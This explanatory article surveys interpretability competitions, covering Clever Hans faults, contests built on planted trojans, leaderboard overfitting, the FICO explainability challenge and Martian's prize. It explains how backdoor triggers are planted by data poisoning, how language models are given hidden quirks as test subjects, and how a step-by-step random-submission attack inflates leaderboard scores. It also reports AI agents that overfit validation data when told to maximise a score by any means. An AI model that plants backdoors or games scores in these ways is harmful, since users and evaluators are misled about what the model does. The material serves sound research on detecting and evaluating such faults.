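# Competitions for Interpretability Tools: What Past Contests Tested and What They Showed

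## Why interpretability tools are hard to score, and what a competition offers

An interpretability competition is a public contest between methods for understanding neural networks. The organisers set a problem about one or more trained networks, such as finding a fault in them, and rank the entrants' answers. Researchers, government agencies and companies have run such contests since 2018, largely because developers of these methods have had trouble showing which ones work.

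A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on example data, so no programmer chooses them and nobody can simply read the network's rules from them. To turn an input into an output, the network also computes intermediate numbers, called activations. An interpretability tool uses a network's behaviour, weights or activations to tell people something about how the network works. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) similarly include any process that describes a system's computations in terms people can understand. A tool can produce, for example, a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most to a decision, or an artificial picture that strongly activates one unit of the network.

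A typical task for an interpretability tool is to find the unexpected feature that makes an image classifier fail. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* for a classifier that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. Their tool divided the model's output score among the input pixels. It assigned much of the "horse" score to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming the picture's source. Cutting out the tag weakened the model's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags, so the accuracy figure did not reveal that the model relied on them.

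That classifier was an older kind of model, not a neural network. The neural network in the same study relied on the horse and rider, but it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that makes photographs square. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that VGG16, a standard image network, similarly uses watermarks in Chinese characters to predict the label "carton". The 2026 review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* reports that hospital identifiers and scanner properties influence models that read medical scans. All of these are natural faults, meaning they arose in ordinary training without anyone intending them.

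### Why a plausible explanation proves little

Lapuschkin and colleagues could confirm their suspicion because a tag is easy to remove and add. Many claims about networks are harder to check, and nobody has a list of the rules a network learned in training to compare them with, the way an image test has labels for which photographs show horses. Researchers can switch off a proposed circuit, a subset of the network's parts thought to carry out some behaviour, and see whether the behaviour changes. Even then, as the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out, the field has no agreed way to decide whether the interpretation is complete.

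Explanations can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found activity that tracked the emotional content of the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. The AI counterpart is applying a tool to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heatmaps, searches for circuits and sparse autoencoders (small networks that split activations into many rarely active features) have all produced plausible findings on such networks. In one demonstration, a simple classifier had some success predicting the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences from the activations of a language model with random weights.

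Running the same tool on a copy of the network with random weights catches some of these errors. This helps less when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well, which can happen because large networks contain redundant pathways, each able to produce the behaviour alone.

Interpretability tools are even harder to score when researchers choose their own tests. Räuker and colleagues criticize papers for presenting hypotheses as conclusions and showcasing the cases where a method worked, often in toy models. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) found that 33% of the papers it reviewed supported an explanation method with only anecdotal evidence, although that share was falling.

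Tests on people are rarer. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers by keyword and found that 128, or 0.7%, tested an explanation method on human participants. The figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and missed papers that mentioned a user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues also cite Nauta's review as finding user tests in one paper out of five. They reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. They were also worried about the quality of the studies, many of which simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

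A numerical score doesn't solve the problem if nobody knows what it means in practice. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into this. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and compared them by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations with few active features. The scores improved, but the team could not tell how small the error had to be before the tool became useful. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

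### Judging a tool by a task

The argument for such tasks is several years older than the DeepMind team's account. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that evaluation in the field rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed that the test should match the claim. If researchers say a tool helps doctors, they should have doctors try it on real diagnoses and count the errors. An experiment that is easier to run gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. A formula is easier still because it needs no people. For example, it might reward explanations with few parts. They recommend formulas mainly where human experiments have already validated that kind of model or explanation.

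They also imagined a large table with a row for every real-world task, a column for every method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. They warned that filling each cell would be expensive because it requires an evaluation in a real application. A competition fills in part of one row, usually with a simplified stand-in for the real task.

Räuker and colleagues took up the proposal and named debugging as the task. They considered a person's remark that a tool's output resembles something to be the weakest evidence for the tool. A prediction that could turn out false was better, and proof that the tool helps engineers do something useful was best. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also want claims to be falsifiable, as well as reproducible and predictive. Räuker and colleagues suggested that one party implant flaws in a network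 and others try to rediscover them, and they recommended competitions for this. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned the idea into a benchmark for tools that explain image networks.

A commenter on the DeepMind team's post objected to letting tasks guide research, arguing that important scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody could have predicted their uses. This is a fair point about how to choose research projects, but it has less force against testing a tool whose makers already recommend it for finding faults.

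### Planting a fault

In most contests, the organisers plant a fault in a network, which gives them an answer key that the entrants don't have. The fault is usually a trojan, also called a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave when a certain feature, called the trigger, appears in the input.

In an invented example, the organisers have 300,000 labelled photographs of everyday objects. They pick 100 at random, paste a small picture of a blue umbrella somewhere in each, and change the label to "violin", whatever the photograph shows. Then they train a network on all 300,000. To fit the 100 poisoned examples, the network has to connect the umbrella with the label "violin", while it learns the ordinary classes from the other 299,900 photographs. After training, it labels a photograph of a bus "bus", but it labels the same photograph "violin" when the umbrella is pasted into one corner.

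The organisers next paste the umbrella onto 1,000 new photographs without violins. If the network classifies 940 of them as violins, the attack success rate is 94%. The network performs almost as well as before on ordinary photographs, so an entrant who runs a normal accuracy test notices nothing. The proportions are realistic because Casper and colleagues also poisoned one image in 3,000 for each pasted trigger. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase or a topic.

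A trojan of this sort resembles a natural fault in that no standard test set contains the trigger, so the user has to discover a feature that is missing from the available data. But unlike with a natural fault, the organisers can mark each proposed trigger, such as "red umbrella" or "guitar", right or wrong.

### The parts of a competition

Suppose the organisers train 60 networks in this way, half with trojans and half without, and ask entrants to tell which are which. Entrants receive 20 of the networks, with the answers, to practise on. They submit a program, and the organisers run it on another 10 networks and publish the score on a public leaderboard during the contest. The remaining 30 networks, which entrants never see, are the hidden test set. The organisers use them once, after the deadline, to compute the final ranking and award the prize. Real contests vary these parts, and some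 use a panel of judges or a survey of human participants instead of a scoring formula.

A competition may use the same task and score as a benchmark, but someone other than the tool's inventor holds the answers and does the marking. Anyone can download a benchmark, try a dozen settings, and publish the best result, whereas competition entrants all have the same rules and deadline. The prize can also attract people with no attachment to a particular method. Entrants can still tune their programs to the leaderboard through repeated submissions, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. The hidden test set exists partly to expose this.

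Competition organisers still make choices that favour some tools over others, such as which faults to plant and what to count as success. Entrants then try to score well by any method the rules allow, including methods that explain nothing about the model.

### Methods and measures that recur

Black-box methods use only a network's inputs and outputs. An entrant given the umbrella network could paste each of 20 small pictures onto each of 500 photographs, run the 10,000 resulting images through the network, and count the answers for each picture. If the network answers "violin" for 470 of the 500 photographs with the umbrella, and for no more than 6 with any other picture, the entrant has found the trigger without looking inside the network.

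White-box methods read the weights or activations. The entrant might find that one internal unit connects to the "violin" output with a weight of 4.1, while no other unit's weight exceeds 0.6, and then search for images that strongly activate that unit. This can work even if the umbrella was not among the entrant's 20 guesses. But a fault may be spread over many units, in which case no single weight stands out.

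A linear probe is a simple white-box tool, a classifier or regression that researchers train on a network's activations to detect some property. For example, if a layer had only two activations, *a* and *b*, a trained probe might compute 2*a* − *b* − 1, where a positive result means "umbrella present". A photograph with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 gives 4, which indicates an umbrella, while one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 gives −1, which indicates none. Real layers often have thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same. Räuker and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, since the network may never use it. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to extract it.

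In many contests, entrants submit a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no, and are graded by AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned networks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean networks scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, the trojaned network scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC can be calculated without a cut-off between "suspicious" and "safe", which is convenient for a contest, but anyone who uses the detector in practice will have to choose one.

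### From planted faults to natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that a planted fault may be much easier to find than a real one, because poisoning tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response. Later experiments on language models support the worry. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained 61 small models, each to show one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods and tuned them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four white-box techniques still did far better on some versions than on others.

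The quirk was often harder to detect when the researchers worked it into the model's original training data than when they added it in a separate round of training afterwards. It was generally harder still to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Natural faults also arise during the main training, so contests that add faults afterwards may overstate how well the tools work. The models had only about a billion weights each, and the pattern could differ in larger ones.

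Careless planting can also make a tool's score too low. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models from the same project and found that some training methods had damaged the models' general abilities. The logit lens, a technique that translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool may therefore score badly because the organisers damaged the network, and might do better on an undamaged one.

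The size and even the direction of the error thus depend on how the organisers made the fault. A contest can establish which entrant did best on the contest's networks, but we also need to judge from each contest's evidence whether a winning score predicts that a tool will be useful on faults nobody planted.

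## What competitions have done for machine learning

Interpretability competitions borrow a format that other parts of machine learning have used since the late 1980s. The computational linguist Mark Liberman calls it the common task framework. It combines shared training data, a shared prediction task, and a referee who scores submissions on hidden test data by a fixed formula, so an entrant's reputation and the elegance of their theory don't affect the score.

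An early case was machine translation, where American research nearly stopped for decades after a harsh official review in the 1960s. It recovered when researchers at IBM obtained Canadian government records in both English and French, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted common tasks for the field. NIST, the US standards institute, kept the test data and did the scoring. In Liberman's experience, error rates on a common task fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, mostly through many small improvements. At 10% a year, an error rate of 20% would fall to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

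Contests also change what skilled people work on. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report on three contests, points out that researchers who write papers mostly tune methods they invented themselves, because papers have to be novel. Contest entrants use whatever they think will win, which can draw attention to good methods that the field has neglected. The report also warns that a contest is not a controlled experiment, because the winning team may have had more time, skill or computing power rather than a better method.

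### ImageNet and the Netflix Prize

In the ImageNet challenge, entrants trained programs on about 1.28 million labelled photographs, then used them to sort new photographs into 1,000 classes. A common score is top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right class is among the program's five best guesses. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives 89% for the best entry of 2013, 93% for the best of 2014, and 96% for the best model of 2018. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, rose from 56.5% for AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, to 82.9% for the best model of 2018. Faster computers surely contributed to these gains, but the shared score let everyone see which ideas worked.

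The Netflix Prize is a better guide to what a contest's host can gain. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-post rental company, offered $1 million for predicting members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Manning's *Ensemble methods* describes the training data as 100 million ratings of 17,000 films by 480,000 members. Netflix withheld the star scores for another 2.8 million ratings. According to the Caltech article *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, Netflix split these at random into a "quiz" set and a "test" set, did not tell entrants which ratings were in which set, and let each team upload predictions once a day.

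Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which squares each miss before averaging and so gives large misses extra weight. If a program misses one rating by half a star and another by one and a half stars, its error is √((0.25 + 2.25)/2), or about 1.12, compared with an average miss of one star.

Forty teams beat Cinematch within three weeks. After a year, the leading team had improved on it by 8.43% with a combination of 107 algorithms, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account from inside Netflix, reports that the company picked out the two best. One was matrix factorisation, which describes every member and every film by a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. Their errors were 0.8914 and 0.8990, and a simple blend of the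 two had an error of 0.88. Netflix's engineers adapted both to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to take account of new ones, and the company was still using them in 2013.

The team that won the grand prize two years later had to blend hundreds of models to pass the 10% mark. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then it had also shifted its focus from predicting ratings to the wider problem of choosing what to show each member. Two algorithms from the first year were therefore worth more to Netflix than the later improvements that won the $1 million prize.

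Anyone who relies on a contest like this assumes that the ranking would hold on new data of the same kind, here more ratings by Netflix members, and that the score measures what people care about, here whether members get better recommendations. A hidden test set can check only the first assumption.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

A leaderboard ranking may fail on fresh data because entrants learn about the test data from their own scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose a contest asks for 12,000 yes-or-no answers. The organisers compute the leaderboard score from 4,000 of them and the final score from the other 8,000, without telling entrants which are which. The attacker proceeds as follows:

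1. Submit many lists of 12,000 random answers.
2. Note each list's leaderboard score, which will be slightly above or below 50% by luck.
3. Discard the lists that scored below 50%.
4. Make a new list by majority vote, giving each question the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

A small example shows why the vote helps. Suppose the leaderboard uses six questions, and three lists of random answers each get four right. If the first list is wrong on questions 1 and 2, the second on 3 and 4, and the third on 5 and 6, then on each question two of the three lists are right, so the majority vote gets all six right.

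With 4,000 questions, each random list gains much less from luck, but the attacker can combine more lists. The score of a random list has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so the lists that survive step 3 are right on about 50.6% of the leaderboard questions on average. After 100 submissions, about 50 lists survive, and their majority vote should score about 53.6%. The expected score is 57.1% after 400 submissions and 61.1% after 1,000, because the gain over 50% grows with the square root of the number of submissions. On the other 8,000 questions, the combined list is still right only half the time, because the leaderboard scores contained no information about them. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with test sets of these sizes and also found that the leaderboard score rose while the final score stayed near 50%.

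Kaggle, the largest host of such contests, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack. Limits on the number of submissions slow it down. An entrant can overfit in a similar way without meaning to, by trying many small variations of a program and combining those that raise the leaderboard score.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives entrants less feedback. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the margin is one percentage point and the entrant's best score is 52%, a submission that scores 52.6% still shows as 52%. One that scores 53.2% shows as 53%, because the Ladder also rounds scores. A version that needs no tuning sets the margin at *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of leaderboard questions and *s* is the standard deviation, across questions, of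 the difference between the new submission's errors and those of the previous best.

Under the Ladder, an attacker learns which lists set a new record but not which others were slightly lucky. Each record makes the next one less likely by a constant factor, so *k* random lists produce only about log *k* records. The bias from the attack is at most proportional to √(log *k*/*n*), compared with √(*k*/*n*) on an ordinary leaderboard. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √*k* by 10 but √(log *k*) by only 1.4. Blum and Hardt proved a somewhat weaker guarantee that covers all strategies, in which the error grows with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*.

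The guarantee assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the organisers need about ten times as much if an entrant has ten accounts.

### How much overfitting contests have shown

When Blum and Hardt rescored a Kaggle contest on photo quality with the Ladder, using its 1,785 valid submissions, the rankings hardly changed because little overfitting had occurred. This turned out to be typical. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared leaderboard scores with final scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 29 of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average gap between the two scores was within two percentage points, and it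 was negative about as often as positive, as one would expect from chance.

The other five had flaws in their design. In one, entrants had to recognise the floor surface under a robot from its sensor readings, and the organisers had not split the data randomly between the leaderboard and the final test. In another, all the test data came from brain recordings of seven people. In the remaining three, the leaderboard set or the final set had only 90 to 209 examples. Among the top 10% of submissions, the researchers saw some signs of real overfitting, but the effect was small. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, which drew more than 24,000 submissions, the leaderboard overstated the accuracy of the top entries by about one point.

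Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Interpretability contests can rarely include that many if each test case is a whole trained network. If a detector classifies 80% of networks correctly in the long run, its score has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 networks, but 7 points on 30. The reassuring results from Kaggle therefore do not automatically apply to contests with a few dozen networks.

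Even with thousands of test examples, the order of the leading entries may be partly luck. In the photo contest, Blum and Hardt used the final test data to compare the top submission on the leaderboard with each of the next nine. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from the top submission. Such a contest can identify a group of good methods but not necessarily the best one.

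Recht and colleagues tested the claim about rankings on ImageNet, whose test images researchers had reused for almost a decade. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, as the original organisers had, and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model's top-1 accuracy fell, by 11 to 14 points for most, but the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed near the bottom, while the best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and stayed in the top three.

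Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost more, since their designers had more years of test results to learn from. Each extra point on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, to about 1.7. Recht and colleagues concede that reusing the test set might have inflated all scores by the same amount, which their experiment could not detect, but that would not change the ranking.

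Overfitting is more common when a program does the tuning, but *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which examined automatic searches for good training settings, found no overfitting in about 60% of runs.

### Why reuse does so little harm, and when it does more

One explanation, with some experimental support, is that good methods are simple to describe. If a winning recipe fits into a few words, it can hold little information about the quirks of one test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), using AI agents that did machine learning research on eight datasets. One agent developed a model with repeated feedback from validation data, which served as the leaderboard. A fresh agent then tried to match the result from the training data and a very short description. In one case, the first agent had made about 30 unusual choices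 in training a language model. A description of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) was enough to reproduce its performance, but one of 8 was not.

Bertran and colleagues also tried a stricter Ladder, in which the agent learned only whether each submission had beaten the previous best. This worked at least as well as giving full numerical scores, and it allows a calculable guarantee. The first of an agent's 50 submissions always sets a record, which leaves about 14 million ways to place the next six records among the other 49. The seventh record-setting model must therefore be one of at most about 14 million possibilities. With *N* possibilities and *n* validation examples, the margin of error is √(ln(2*N*/δ)/(2*n*)), where δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. For 5,000 examples, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh, so it only about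 doubles when the number of possibilities rises from one to 14 million.

The same agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Ordinary research therefore avoids overfitting partly because of how people behave, and a large prize gives entrants a reason to behave differently. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) extends the Ladder to leaderboards with several criteria, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a related safeguard to AI agents that repeatedly use one benchmark to decide which changes to themselves to keep.

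Rules that let some entrants choose which scores to publish can distort a ranking even if nobody tunes anything. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of their preferred version. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Part of the gain is chance, since the highest of ten equally noisy scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high. The study confirmed on the live site that a company could gain this way even by submitting identical models.

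### Whether the score measures the right thing

Rankings from well-run contests with large test sets usually change little on new data of the same kind. There is much less evidence that the scores measure what people care about, because checking this requires a result from outside the contest.

Recht and colleagues found that a small change in the kind of data can greatly affect accuracy. They suspected that their new photographs were slightly harder than the old ones, so they assembled two more test sets from the same pool. For one, they chose the photographs that the largest share of human labellers had matched to the class. Average accuracy was 2 points higher on this set than on the original images and 12 points lower on the main new set, although every label in both new sets was correct. The 14-point difference was as large as the full range of accuracy among the neural networks that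 came after AlexNet, excluding a few about as accurate as AlexNet. An ImageNet score therefore poorly predicts how often a model will be right about photographs collected by someone else, even though the ranking of models is informative.

The Netflix contest's task itself differed from the company's goal. Amatriain calls rating error a "proxy question", which Netflix chose because it was easier to measure than the quality of recommendations. Netflix wanted members to pick something and enjoy it enough to come back. A predicted rating is only one factor in that, along with others such as a film's popularity and the variety of the selection. Chatbot Arena has a similar weakness. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular with the Arena's voters.

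Anderson-Cook (2019) warns in *How to Host a Data Competition* that, without careful planning, the winning solutions may fit the supplied data too closely to work on the host's real problem. She recommends following the contest with a separate analysis of how each entry did on different kinds of cases, since a single total score can hide a method's failure on the cases the host cares about most.

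Interpretability contests measure success at finding planted faults, as Netflix's contest measured error in predicting ratings. To learn whether a winning tool also helps with natural faults, researchers have to test it on models that have such faults and compare the results with those of people who worked without it.

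## Contests decided by expert judges

A contest that asks for a good explanation instead of a planted fault has no answer key, so its organisers have to rely on people's judgement. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge as the first public contest in explainable AI that they know of.

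### The FICO challenge

FICO, whose credit scores most American lenders use, launched the challenge in December 2017 with Google and academics from five universities. American lenders have to give rejected applicants a reason. According to Quartz, FICO believed that financial institutions could not adopt methods such as deep neural networks until somebody found a way to explain their decisions.

FICO released anonymised data on homeowners who had asked for a credit line of $5,000 to $150,000 secured on their homes. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) reports that the data set had 10,459 records with 23 variables each, such as the length of the customer's credit history. Entrants had to predict whether a customer would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half did. FICO also required the predictions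 to move in a sensible direction when certain variables changed. For example, a more recent missed payment could never improve a customer's rating.

Entrants had to supply predictions, a global explanation of the model as a whole, and local explanations of single decisions. DQINDIA's *FICO Announces Winners of Inaugural xML Challenge* reports that a team from IBM Research won the first prize of $5,000 and a team from New York University won the second prize of $2,000. A team led from Duke University received $3,000 and a separate FICO Recognition Award for exceeding the organisers' expectations.

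### A model that needs no separate explanation

Most entrants trained a black box (a model too complicated for a person to follow) and then added a method to explain it. The Duke team instead built a model that people could read directly. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) explains that they did so because each of the 23 variables already means something to a lender, so the learning algorithm does not have to construct useful features. On data like this, most methods are about equally accurate, and a black box has little advantage.

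Their "two-layer additive risk model" is a points system:

1. The team sorted the 23 variables into ten groups of one to four related variables, such as those about missed payments.
2. Within each group, an applicant gains or loses points according to which thresholds each variable crosses.
3. The model converts each group's total *z* into a probability of default with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which turns 0 into 50% and large positive totals into values near 100%.
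4. It multiplies the ten probabilities by ten weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies the same formula again to get the final risk.

One group contains a single variable, an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, where higher estimates mean lower risk. An applicant gets 0.782 points if the estimate is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, another 0.595 if below 76, and another 0.768 if below 81. Everyone with a recorded estimate loses 1.094 points. An estimate of 33 is below all four thresholds and gives 1.799 points, while an estimate of 73 is below only two and gives 0.269. The team did not allow negative points for the thresholds, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk, as FICO required.

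For one demonstration applicant, the model predicts a 95.2% risk of default. Missed payments contribute the most to the final sum (1.973), followed by the length of the credit history (1.947), and a loan officer can open either group to see the arithmetic. The team's software also looks for short patterns in the predictions. For example, the model predicts a high risk for all 700 people in the data whose outside estimate is at most 63 and who use at least 73% of their credit limit. Chen and colleagues call these patterns summaries because the model calculates risk from the points, not the patterns.

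To compare accuracy, Chen and colleagues split the data into ten parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other nine. They tried most of the rival models on two sets of inputs, the original variables and the Duke model's thresholds. The table shows the results with thresholds, which were better, and the results for IBM's rules.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's two-layer model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
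| XGBoost (many small decision trees combined) | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| IBM's rules | 71.1% | 0.621 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one part of the data to another, so the order of the top few models means little. With the original variables, the neural networks were only 67% to 70% accurate. The Duke team ran this comparison itself and may have tuned its own model more carefully than the others. But *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), an account from IBM, also reports that the best accuracy of any model was about 74%, so more careful tuning would probably not have made the black boxes much more accurate.

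IBM's winning entry was simpler still, with just two rules of three conditions each. It classified customers only by whether they met all three conditions of either rule. Arya and colleagues give its accuracy as 72%. Chen and colleagues object that the rules ignore missed payments and the length of the credit history, which lenders normally consider, and that a yes-or-no answer cannot rank applicants by risk. The AUC of 0.62 they report for the rules probably exaggerates this weakness. If ties count as half, a yes-or-no classifier that is right 71% of the time on evenly split data should have an AUC of about 0.71.

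### How the judges scored the entries

Chen and colleagues complain that nobody announced the judging procedure in advance, but other sources partly contradict this. A summary of the challenge on Data Science Central told entrants that data scientists at FICO would evaluate the explanations qualitatively. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) quotes a more specific criterion, "how well data scientists can use the explanation" to predict selected cases, although FICO may have added it late. The paper points out that an algorithm could do well on this criterion by predicting accurately, without explaining anything.

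In the organisers' final test, data scientists who knew the field read the explanations and predicted the model's output without seeing it. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%, according to Arya and colleagues, who learned the formula from a FICO presentation. FICO said the winning team, from IBM, had the highest score, but it did not disclose the scores, so IBM's margin is unclear.

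Two short rules suit such a test well because a reader can apply them in seconds. Chen and colleagues report that the judges saw only four cases per entry. If a judge made one prediction per case, a single lucky guess would raise accuracy by 25 percentage points and the total score by 17.5. A judge who guessed on all four cases would get them all right one time in 16.

The judges could not use the interactive displays that entrants had built. These included Duke's display and probably a central part of the New York entry. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* profiles the New York team, two undergraduates and their professor. The students later published an interactive tool for counterfactual explanations, which show what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision.

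More seriously, the judges could not check whether an explanation matched the model's calculation. Suppose a black box rejects four applicants because of missed payments, but the explanation given is their short credit histories. If all four do have short histories, a judge who trusts this false explanation will correctly predict all four rejections. The IBM and Duke entries avoided this error because their rules and points were the models themselves.

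FICO judged the entries itself for the Recognition Award and ranked Duke first. Its citation praised the transparent model and the display, but Chen and colleagues do not know how FICO compared the entries. In 2018 they had wondered whether a readable model would suit FICO, since a lender might prefer to keep a "secret sauce". They took the award as a sign that it did, but a $3,000 prize is much weaker evidence than a decision to use such a model for real loans would be.

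### Rudin and Radin's lesson, and how far it carries

Cynthia Rudin, a member of the Duke team, and Joanna Radin discuss the contest in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). They write that the goal was to create a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team "did not follow the rules". They ask whether black boxes are as unnecessary in much of the real world as they were in the contest.

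The story that the Duke team alone broke the rules is overstated. The summary on Data Science Central calls for models "with both high accuracy and explainability" and does not require a black box. In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote only that the guidelines did not necessarily call for a fully readable model. IBM's winning entry was also readable without a separate explanation. The wider criticism has better support. According to the Duke team, the vast majority of entrants built black boxes even though doing so had no benefit on this data.

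This is less clear for images or language. In a credit record, "months since last missed payment" is meaningful by itself, whereas a person can learn almost nothing from a single pixel. An image classifier has to construct features such as edges and wheels from many pixels, and these features are the part that is hard to interpret. The Duke team's argument therefore does not cover such data. The blog Skeptric called Rudin and Radin's essay hyperbolic for claiming that interpretable models always work as well as black boxes, but found Rudin's tutorials more careful on this point.

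*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) also includes computer vision among the areas where readable models could replace black boxes, and in slides published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Rudin states that readable models can match the accuracy of deep networks in that area. Even if she is right about image classifiers, the FICO result is little evidence about general-purpose language models, which have no list of 23 meaningful inputs. Her advice also doesn't help people who need to examine a network that is already in use. Most later interpretability contests give entrants a trained network and don't let them replace it.

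### Martian's million-dollar prize

Martian, a company that develops interpretability methods, has offered a prize for research on networks of this kind. Particle News reported the $1 million offer in its coverage of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in late 2025. In its call for submissions, Martian set out four objections that a sceptic could make to current work:

- Its explanations do not generalise. They often fit the examples that researchers studied without capturing the algorithm that the model runs.
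- It is not useful. Engineers rely on few of its tools, and simple baselines often beat sophisticated methods on practical tasks.
- It is incomplete. Researchers found a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to…". The circuit does not explain how the model works out what pronouns refer to in ordinary text.
- It does not scale. Detailed analysis takes great effort even on tiny models. It usually covers a single pass through the network, whereas newer systems reason over many passes and use outside tools.

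Martian focused on models that write computer code, partly because it considers code generation the largest industrial use of language models. Code is also easy to test, because a program has an exact meaning and researchers can run it and inspect every intermediate value. If a researcher claims that one internal feature of a model records whether a variable holds text or a number, they can alter the feature and check whether the model starts to write code that confuses the two. This is a sharper test than asking whether an essay has changed in tone. But running the program shows only what the generated code does, so researchers still have to test their explanation of how the network came to write it.

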